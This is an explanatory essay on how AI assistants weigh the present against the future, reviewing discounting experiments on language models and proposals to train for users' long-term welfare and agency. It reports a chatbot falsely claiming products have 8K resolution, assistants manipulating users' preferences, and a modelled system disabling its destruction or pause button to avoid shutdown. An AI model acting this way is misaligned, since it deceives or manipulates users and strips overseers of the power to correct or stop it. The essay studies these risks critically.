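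The user trial was a poor safeguard because, like the new signal, it relied heavily on whether people liked the replies at the time. Sharma and colleagues later found a similar mismatch in users' ratings of Claude, which were higher than average for potentially disempowering conversations. OpenAI could see the flattery within two days of the full release, but two days of monitoring would not have revealed a gradual loss of skill.

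### What models choose when researchers offer them money

Researchers usually measure a finished model's time preferences by asking it to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model treated as equal to $1,000 now. If that sum was $2,000, for example, the discount factor for that delay was 0.5.

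GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic discount curve and did not fit a constant discount rate. Hyperbolic discounting can lead people to reverse their preferences. The hyperbolic formula fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues infer that larger models place considerable weight on future value.

The shape of the curve alone does not support that inference. The curve's steepness depends on k, the number that multiplies the days of delay in the hyperbolic formula (0.1 in the earlier example). At a k of 0.013, a typical figure for people, a sum due in five years keeps only 4% of its value. At a constant discount rate of 5% a year, it would keep 78%. A hyperbolic curve eventually flattens, but the sum may have very little of its value left by then.

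*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the level of k in language models with human results. Several models, including two small ones from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, answered a standard questionnaire of 27 money choices. The paper reports values of k 3 to 8 times lower than the human figure. The smallest gap came from a test in which the model had to answer as a heroin user. Without that instruction, k was 5 to 8 times lower.

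They then tested the Qwen models with a second method, raising or lowering the later sum until a model's answer switched. The same models now looked less patient than people. The table converts each k into the present value of $100.

| Method | Who answered | k | $100 in 30 days | $100 in 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | $95 | $78 |
| Questionnaire | Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $93 | $69 |
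| Questionnaire | People | 0.013 | $72 | $30 |
| Search for the switching point | Qwen3-4B | 0.018 (median) | $65 | $24 |
| Search for the switching point | Qwen3-8B | 0.057 (median) | $37 | $9 |

The search found a switching point for only 8 of the 27 questions with Qwen3-8B, so its median is not very informative. The human figure comes from the questionnaire, and people's results might also differ under a search. Still, if a model has settled preferences, its results should not change this much with the method.

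Asking the smaller model to explain its reasoning before choosing made its choices worse. It turned down $85 in a week for $31 today, citing inflation among its reasons, then also turned down $620 in a week. When it answered as a heroin user, it gave nearly the same argument for taking $47 at once whether the later sum was $924 or $925. Yet it chose the immediate money in the first case and the delayed money in the second, so the written reasoning evidently did not determine the answer.

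### Whether models respect a deadline

A patient model can still make a bad choice if it ignores when the user needs the money. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested this by having 30 models choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Many prompts gave a date by which the result mattered. If that date was one, two or five years away, only the smaller sum would arrive in time. The table shows how often four of the models chose the ten-year option.

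| Date that matters | Right answer | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0% | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 0% | 82% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 0% | 92% | 53% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Most of the 30 models failed, but the failures were concentrated among small models. The large commercial models, including the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The second Qwen model nearly always chose based on the order of the options, usually picking whichever came first, although it looks undecided in the table.

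Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute Claude's perfect scores to a crude rule, "under ten years, take the early money", rather than to reasoning about the deadline. Their test can hardly distinguish the two, since the larger sum always arrived after ten years and correct reasoning would produce the same pattern. Varying the date of the later payment would help separate them. They have better evidence against the smaller Claude models, whose answers began to depend on the order of the options at horizons of twenty and fifty years.

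The order of the options also mattered when the prompt gave no deadline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the ten-year option 94% of the time when it came second and 17% when it came first, so its 55% average describes neither case. Claude Opus 4.7 took it 94% of the time overall and GPT-5.4 took it 88%, and order affected them much less. These two seem to lean toward the later sum, though the offers were generous. Even the least generous, $100,000 in ten years instead of $20,000 in six months, returns about 18% a year. A model could therefore accept it every time and still discount money at five times the British Treasury's rate.

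The group also changed a model's preference directly by adding a fixed pattern to the internal activity of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 as it ran. This multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, though adding the pattern more strongly made the model's writing worse. They did not retrain the model or change any discount factor, which is further reason not to infer a finished model's preferences from its training settings.

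### Why the results disagree

Other studies have also produced inconsistent results. *LLM economicus?* (2024) offered sums of up to $1,000 at delays from one month to fifty years and found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than people do. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found no orderly discounting in most of the models they tested, which came from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families. They modelled how the chance of choosing the later sum depends on the delay and on the premium for waiting. The premium needed for Qwen3-4B to choose the later sum fell as the delay grew, whereas it normally rises. Qwen3-8B behaved more sensibly, but turning its step-by-step reasoning on or off changed the premium it required.

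Differences between models explain some of this, since some studies tested small open models and others tested large commercial ones. They cannot explain all of it, because two studies tested GPT-4o and got opposite results. In *Utility Engineering*, its answers formed a smooth curve. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) offered it about 20 cents after one week or four. Its answers were so scattered that the researchers compared models like it to random number generators.

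The size of the sums may be part of the reason. People discount small sums more steeply than large ones, and a few cents may be too little to produce any clear pattern in a model's answers. The delays also differed, and a curve fitted to choices over weeks may not hold over decades.

Researchers also treated inconsistent answers differently. Mazeika and colleagues left models without a consistent discount curve out of their main analysis, whereas Tak and colleagues reported the inconsistency as a finding. Both can be right, because some models discount hyperbolically in some tests and many others show no stable preference to measure.

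The studies also differed in whose preferences they asked about. *EconEvals* (2025) has the model choose on behalf of a user. Mazyaki and colleagues told models to answer as a man, a woman, a finance minister or someone living through a disaster, among others. They also told 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. Only two, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini, shifted their answers about as far as the test allowed, and GPT-4o moved slightly in the wrong direction. These two also chose later payments when told to act as a finance minister, and earlier ones in a disaster. None of the 12 changed its answers based on whether the person lived in Iran, Europe or the United States.

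Even the language of the question can affect how patient a model appears. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) found that GPT was more patient in languages that mark the future only weakly, such as German, where a speaker can say "it rains tomorrow". Researchers have reported the same difference among human speakers. The most likely explanation is that the model reproduces patterns in the text it learned from, which would also explain why it has no single discount rate. A value of k for a language model is therefore best read as applying only to the model and prompts tested.

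*EconEvals* takes some sensible precautions against these problems. It repeats each question 20 times, swaps the order of the options in half of the repetitions, and calculates an interest rate only if the answers are consistent enough. It also tests whether a model can apply an interest rate given in the prompt, since a model that can't may simply be bad at the arithmetic.

### Why choices about money say little about welfare

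Suppose a user can earn 5% a year on her savings and asks an assistant whether to take $1,000 now or $1,200 in three years. Waiting would earn her about 6.3% a year, so if both payments are certain and she does not need the money sooner, the assistant should recommend waiting. If the later payment were only $1,100, it should recommend taking the $1,000 now. Neither answer depends on whether her welfare in three years matters less than her welfare today.

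The answers are even harder to interpret when the question is about the model's own preferences. A language model has no use for money, so its answer may only reflect what people tend to write about such choices.

Applying the measured curves to welfare also gives results that hardly anyone would defend. The lowest k in the table, 0.0016, makes a model look several times more patient than people, yet it still removes 37% of a benefit's value in the first year. At that k, the 10 units of harm prevented by the restriction from the earlier sections count as 6.3, and the 31 units it causes count as about 2.3. A model that discounted welfare this way would approve the restriction, even though it fails at any constant rate below 5.3%. The questionnaire covers delays of days and months, which does not justify extending its curve to forty years. But a reader who knows only that a model is more patient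 than people might expect it to protect her later life, and a low k does not support that expectation.

None of these discounting experiments asked a model to weigh a user's welfare at different dates. Mazeika and colleagues asked about years of healthy life in another part of their study, but they compared whose years they were, not when they came. A more relevant test would give an assistant a student's homework the evening before it is due, without mentioning her exam in June, and record whether the assistant gives her the answers or teaches her the method.

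## Should AI systems be made to look further ahead?

Ratings given straight after a reply miss harm that appears later. Denton and colleagues call this failing "alignment myopia" and want developers to train assistants for people's long-term well-being. Developers could judge replies by their later effects, or they could take the riskier option of building a system that plans for those effects itself.

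### The argument from alignment myopia

Denton and colleagues argue that people's immediate ratings are not a good guide to what benefits them later, because people often favour immediate satisfaction and change their minds. People also use assistants so often that effects too small to notice in one conversation can build up. Since training shapes the behaviour behind these effects, Denton and colleagues conclude that developers should change what they train for.

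Their review sets the early value of AI use against possible later costs in four areas. The table gives a selection.

| Area | Early value | Possible later cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Less effort, faster work, help with brainstorming | Weaker recall and judgement, ideas that grow more alike, less shared knowledge |
| Relationships | Company, practice for hard conversations | Weaker social skills, less patience with other people |
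| Emotions | Comfort at any hour | Dependence, lower tolerance of conflict |
| Identity and agency | Confidence, a place to explore without being judged | Less trust in one's own judgement, less sense of owning one's work |

The evidence for the later harms is very uneven. Studies that followed people for months support some of them, but the loss of shared knowledge is so far speculation. The table also gives no sizes or dates, so nobody can use it to work out whether the harms exceed the benefits.

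Denton and colleagues want researchers to turn long-term studies of users into measures that developers can train on, and to collect feedback on whole conversations and on months of use. They would keep immediate usefulness as one aim among several. They also draw a warning from recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos people see. Companies moved from counting clicks to measuring how long users stay, but users may stay because they are addicted.

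Oberman's model shows why this warning matters. Its approval-seeking adviser cultivates reliance only when it is patient enough, so a longer horizon makes an assistant worse if it still seeks approval. The alignment-myopia argument is a good reason to measure later welfare, but a much weaker reason to make the system itself more patient.

### Rating advice after its consequences

One way to measure later welfare is to let people see the outcome of a reply before they rate it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping chatbot. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution and the shop had none. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two of the televisions had it, while one trained on ratings given in hindsight said that none did.

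During training, a language model took the place of real customers. It chose whether to buy a television, was told whether the purchase met the customer's requirement, and only then rated the chatbot. The simulated outcomes can be wrong, but the chatbot can't improve them by sounding optimistic as long as the simulator isn't shown what the chatbot told the customer.

The group then gave both kinds of chatbot to 200 people.

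| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would have had no reason to replace the misleading chatbot.

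This is strong evidence that hindsight helps against false advice. The evidence is weaker for a slow loss of skill, because participants learned the later outcome, a single fact about a product, within the same session. Simulating what a year of ready-made answers does to a student would require a good model of how skills develop and fade, which research on users has not yet produced. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

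### Measuring what people are able to do

Other researchers would give the system a direct measure of human agency. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that an AI system should aim to increase people's power, meaning their ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. The system does not have to know which of those goals a person actually has. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a revised version from a list of axioms. For one person at one moment, with the exponent they favour, the measure is

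power = log₂ (C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …)

C₁ is the chance that she would attain the first goal if it were her goal, reduced a little for each step of delay, and the same goes for every other goal. Squaring these chances gives more weight to options that people can rely on. If she can attain either of two goals for certain, her power is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, each of which leads to one of two outcomes, she has a 50% chance at each of four goals. The squares of those chances add up to 1, so her power is log₂ 1, or zero.

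The measure also limits how far the system can give up later power to gain power now. For each period, 2^(−P) is multiplied by a discount factor, where P is power in that period, and the system tries to keep the total low. This formula uses the simplest value of the parameter that sets how much unevenness over time matters. The table compares three plans with the same total number of bits over two periods.

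| Power in period 1, then period 2 | Total at a discount factor of 0.9 (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 3 bits, then 1 | 0.575 |
| 2 bits, then 2 | 0.475 |
| 1 bit, then 3 | 0.613 |

The steady plan is best unless the discount factor is below 0.5. Giving the future at least that much weight is useful protection against a policy that helps now but wears down agency later.

Heitzig and Potham nevertheless include an "Impatience" axiom, under which moving power to an earlier date always improves the total. This is pure time preference applied to agency. They offer no separate argument for it, and they don't need it to keep the sum finite, because their model always ends after a limited number of steps. Anyone who accepts temporal neutrality could drop the axiom.

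The measure can make a system sensibly cautious. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and values a goal 1% less for each step of delay. Under the formula, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.89 if the system obeys at once, and 0.96 if it asks her to confirm. A second confirmation would lower that chance slightly, so the system asks only once.

A more serious problem is that the measure counts what a person can attain with the system's help. Oberman's driver, who can no longer find her own way, has lost no power by this standard as long as the assistant keeps giving directions. Heitzig and Potham suggest fixing this by making the system assume a small chance that it will start acting randomly or against people, so that what she could do without it would also count. They have not tested the measure on real people, and they call for independent attempts to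 find its faults.

### Scoring agency separately from reward

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that doing what users intend is not enough, because an AI system can influence what people intend, and people are poor at noticing when they lose control. The paper defines agency as the future availability of options and freedoms that lead to well-being. This requires a person to have several valuable goals to choose from and the means to achieve them.

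They give each goal a value, f, which reflects both how much it would contribute to her long-term well-being and how able she is to achieve it. Her agency is the sum of these values. When the system considers an action, it predicts the value of each goal afterwards and multiplies any value that has fallen by a penalty factor, ζ. It then chooses the action with the highest total of

expected approval, given what she intends + penalised agency score

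The score is separate so that a large enough penalty can outweigh any gain in approval. But the formula has a flaw. Suppose she has three goals worth 10 each and ζ is 0.2. One action raises the first goal to 22 and halves the other two. Another raises the first goal to 32 and destroys the other two.

| Action | Goal values afterwards | Plain sum | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 30 |
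| Halve two goals | 22, 5, 5 | 32 | 24 |
| Destroy two goals | 32, 0, 0 | 32 | 32 |

The penalty factor ζ rules out halving two goals but not destroying them, because multiplying zero by ζ still gives zero. Mitelut and colleagues introduced ζ to stop gains in some goals from justifying the complete loss of others, so the formula fails in the case they most wanted to prevent. Subtracting a penalty based on the size of each fall would fix this.

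They also simulated how a truthful, well-meaning adviser could narrow someone's choices. A simulated person repeatedly chooses among four actions that are equally rewarding in the long run. When only random influences change how much she values each action, she keeps choosing all four about equally often. They then added an adviser that recommends whichever action it thinks she values most, and each recommendation slightly raises how much she values that action. The adviser's influence was 1/200 as large as the random influences, but after 10,000 rounds she was choosing the same action almost every time.

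The reason is that random influences mostly cancel, whereas the adviser keeps pushing in one direction. The net effect of 10,000 random pushes with a typical size of 1 is typically about 100, while 10,000 steady pushes of 0.005 add up to 50. Giving the adviser only her original values slowed the narrowing but did not prevent it. A fixed limit on how far the adviser could change a valuation kept her options open. However, the researchers imposed that limit by hand, so the simulation did not test their formula for agency. They also assumed that recommendations change people's values, which an experiment would need to establish.

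Work since then has made the idea more precise. Among the studies Oberman cites, Sturgeon and colleagues built a benchmark in 2025 for how well AI systems support users' agency. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner found that a system built to empower one person can disempower bystanders. Oberman examines two limits imposed on an AI adviser from outside. A low cap on the share of a person's decisions that can follow the adviser preserves most of what she could secure alone. Erasing the adviser's influence after short enough sessions removes its incentive to cultivate reliance. But neither measure reverses harm already done or stops her unaided skills from fading. A cap also blocks good advice, and a reset erases useful memories.

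### Overruling people and changing what they want

A system that acts for a person's later good may refuse what she asks for today. Denton and colleagues accept that this raises a problem of paternalism, and they want developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what horizon and by which values. An assistant can partly address the paternalism problem by mentioning a later downside and then doing as she asks. A short horizon isn't neutral either, since it always gives priority to what she wants now.

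The main developers have written principles of this kind. Anthropic, in its January 2026 constitution for Claude, asks the model to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. OpenAI, in the October 2025 revision of its Model Spec, tells its models not to encourage users' isolation or emotional reliance on the model. Neither principle specifies how many months or years ahead an assistant should look.

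Asking what someone would endorse is also complicated, because an assistant can influence the answer. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. If developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it might learn to soothe her worries about health because that works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would end up eating badly and being truly satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

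In another of their examples, an assistant can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He rates the first attempt at −100, but once he has changed, he rates each later one at +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, a longer horizon favors changing him, because the total for influencing him is −100 over one round, zero over two and +100 over three.

Holding the assistant to a person's original preferences does not solve this, because if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training starts, the assistant will keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was so cautious that the assistant often did nothing. They consider adjusting the horizon useful but imperfect, since shortening it can create other incentives to influence people.

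Later writers have taken up the same problem. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their conversations with AI, so a system helps produce the signals its developers train it on. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem to populations, whose values also shift between generations.

Measures of agency avoid part of this difficulty. Heitzig and Potham's measure counts the goals Alice could attain, whichever of them she wants, so an assistant gains nothing by making her want unhealthy food. But they expect that their system might still give people false beliefs about one another if that would help them coordinate.

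### Late results and long-range plans

Late outcomes are hard to observe and harder to trace to a particular reply. Someone who has become lonelier after a year with an assistant may also have moved house or lost a job. Denton and colleagues add that panel and diary studies are difficult to run on a large scale and usually produce results after developers have finished the model. A trial would need about 6,300 people in each group to detect an effect as small as 0.05 standard deviations with 80% power.

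Developers could randomly assign users to an assistant that coaches or one that supplies finished work, and compare the groups months later. This would measure the effect of a general way of responding, which training can also change, without having to trace an outcome to one reply. Early tests of what users can do unaided would give some warning before the final comparison. Neither method would help with effects that take a decade to appear.

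Long-range aims can also give a system reasons to acquire resources and resist correction, since both help it pursue almost any distant goal. For most parameter values in Heitzig and Potham's own model, the system leaves a pause button working but disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. With a discount factor of 0.99, a permanent loss counts about a hundred times as much as one that lasts a single step. If people depend on the system heavily enough, it may disable the pause button too.

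Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether this is undesirable, because the system resists shutdown only when it calculates that people will have more power if it survives. That is little reassurance, since people may want to shut it down because they think its calculations are wrong.

Developers can take later effects into account without giving the system long-range aims. *MONA* (2025) proposes rewarding each action only for its immediate result plus an overseer's estimate of how much it improves future prospects. The system then has no reason to learn a hidden plan with a later payoff, because carrying one out would earn no extra reward. The system may still learn to mislead the overseer within a single step, which *MONA* treats as an easier problem, and it will be no more far-sighted than the overseer. For an assistant that gives personal advice, these drawbacks seem worth accepting.

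### A year of difficult messages

Suppose a woman asks an adviser every evening to write a message she is dreading, to her landlord, her manager or her sister. The adviser can write it or coach her while she writes it. If the adviser writes it, she is 2 welfare units better off that evening than if it coaches her (the numbers here are invented). But each message it writes makes every later day 0.01 units worse, because she gets less practice for conversations the adviser cannot have for her.

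An adviser with a horizon of one reply always writes the message. This may be the best service on the first evening, but the adviser still does it on the two-hundredth.

With a horizon of one year, the adviser weighs 3.65 units of later damage against the 2 units gained tonight, so it coaches her. The break-even horizon is 200 days. If the year ended on a fixed date, the adviser would coach for roughly the first 165 evenings and then write everything itself on the last 200, because the damage would no longer have time to exceed the benefit. The horizon therefore has to move forward each day.

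Even then, the result depends on a guess about her. If the real loss were 0.004 units a day, it would total 1.46 units over the year, and coaching would leave her 0.54 units worse off each time. If she has dyslexia and never expects to write such messages unaided, coaching may bring her very little. An adviser that maximised her welfare over the year would also have a reason to make her like being coached, which is the problem Carroll and colleagues describe.

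A different rule lets her choose the horizon. On a calm day, the adviser explains the likely trade-off and asks what she wants. She might ask it to write to her landlord, whose flat she is leaving next month, but to coach her in dealing with her sister, whom she hopes to know for another forty years. The adviser then only has to follow her instructions, so it needs no long-range aims of its own.

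Her choice may not last, however. She might choose coaching in January and then ask for a finished message every evening because she is tired. This looks like a preference reversal caused by hyperbolic discounting, though she may have learned that coaching does not suit her. The adviser should probably write the message when she asks, unless she told it in advance to hold her to the plan. It could also tell her each month how many messages she wrote herself.

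After a year of receiving finished messages from the AI, she might choose to continue because she no longer believes she can write her own. Writing one without help before she renews the choice would give her a better measure of her ability than her confidence does. With that check, leaving the choice to her seems the best of these rules for an adult's private messages. For a ten-year-old, a parent or teacher would have to help set the horizon.

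### Public decisions

An official who asks an AI system for advice is choosing for other people, so the official's own preferred time horizon has no special authority. Whoever sets the discount rate can determine the outcome of a decision like the one about the restriction.

A government that answers to a legislature should set the discount rate once for all departments and publish its reasons. Britain already does something close to this. The developer should not set the rate, because a default built into one widely used model could apply in dozens of countries that never adopted it. Nor should the model, since many models' answers about time change with the order of the options. The department that wants the project has an obvious reason to favour a rate that supports it.

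The AI system could still help with the empirical parts of the discount rate, such as by forecasting growth and estimating hazard rates. It should take δ and the time horizon from the government's published rules, and say so in its advice. It should also show the undiscounted effects for each year and the discount rate at which the verdict changes, so that opponents of the policy can check whether the result depends on the rate. If the government has set no rate, the system should give the verdict at several rates and recommend none of them.

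People not yet born cannot vote on the discount rate, and an elected government may neglect them. That is a reason to require a second calculation with δ set to zero, as the British Treasury has done for projects lasting more than fifty years. It does not entitle an AI system to replace the official rate with its own, however good its reasons, because voters could not see or reverse the change.
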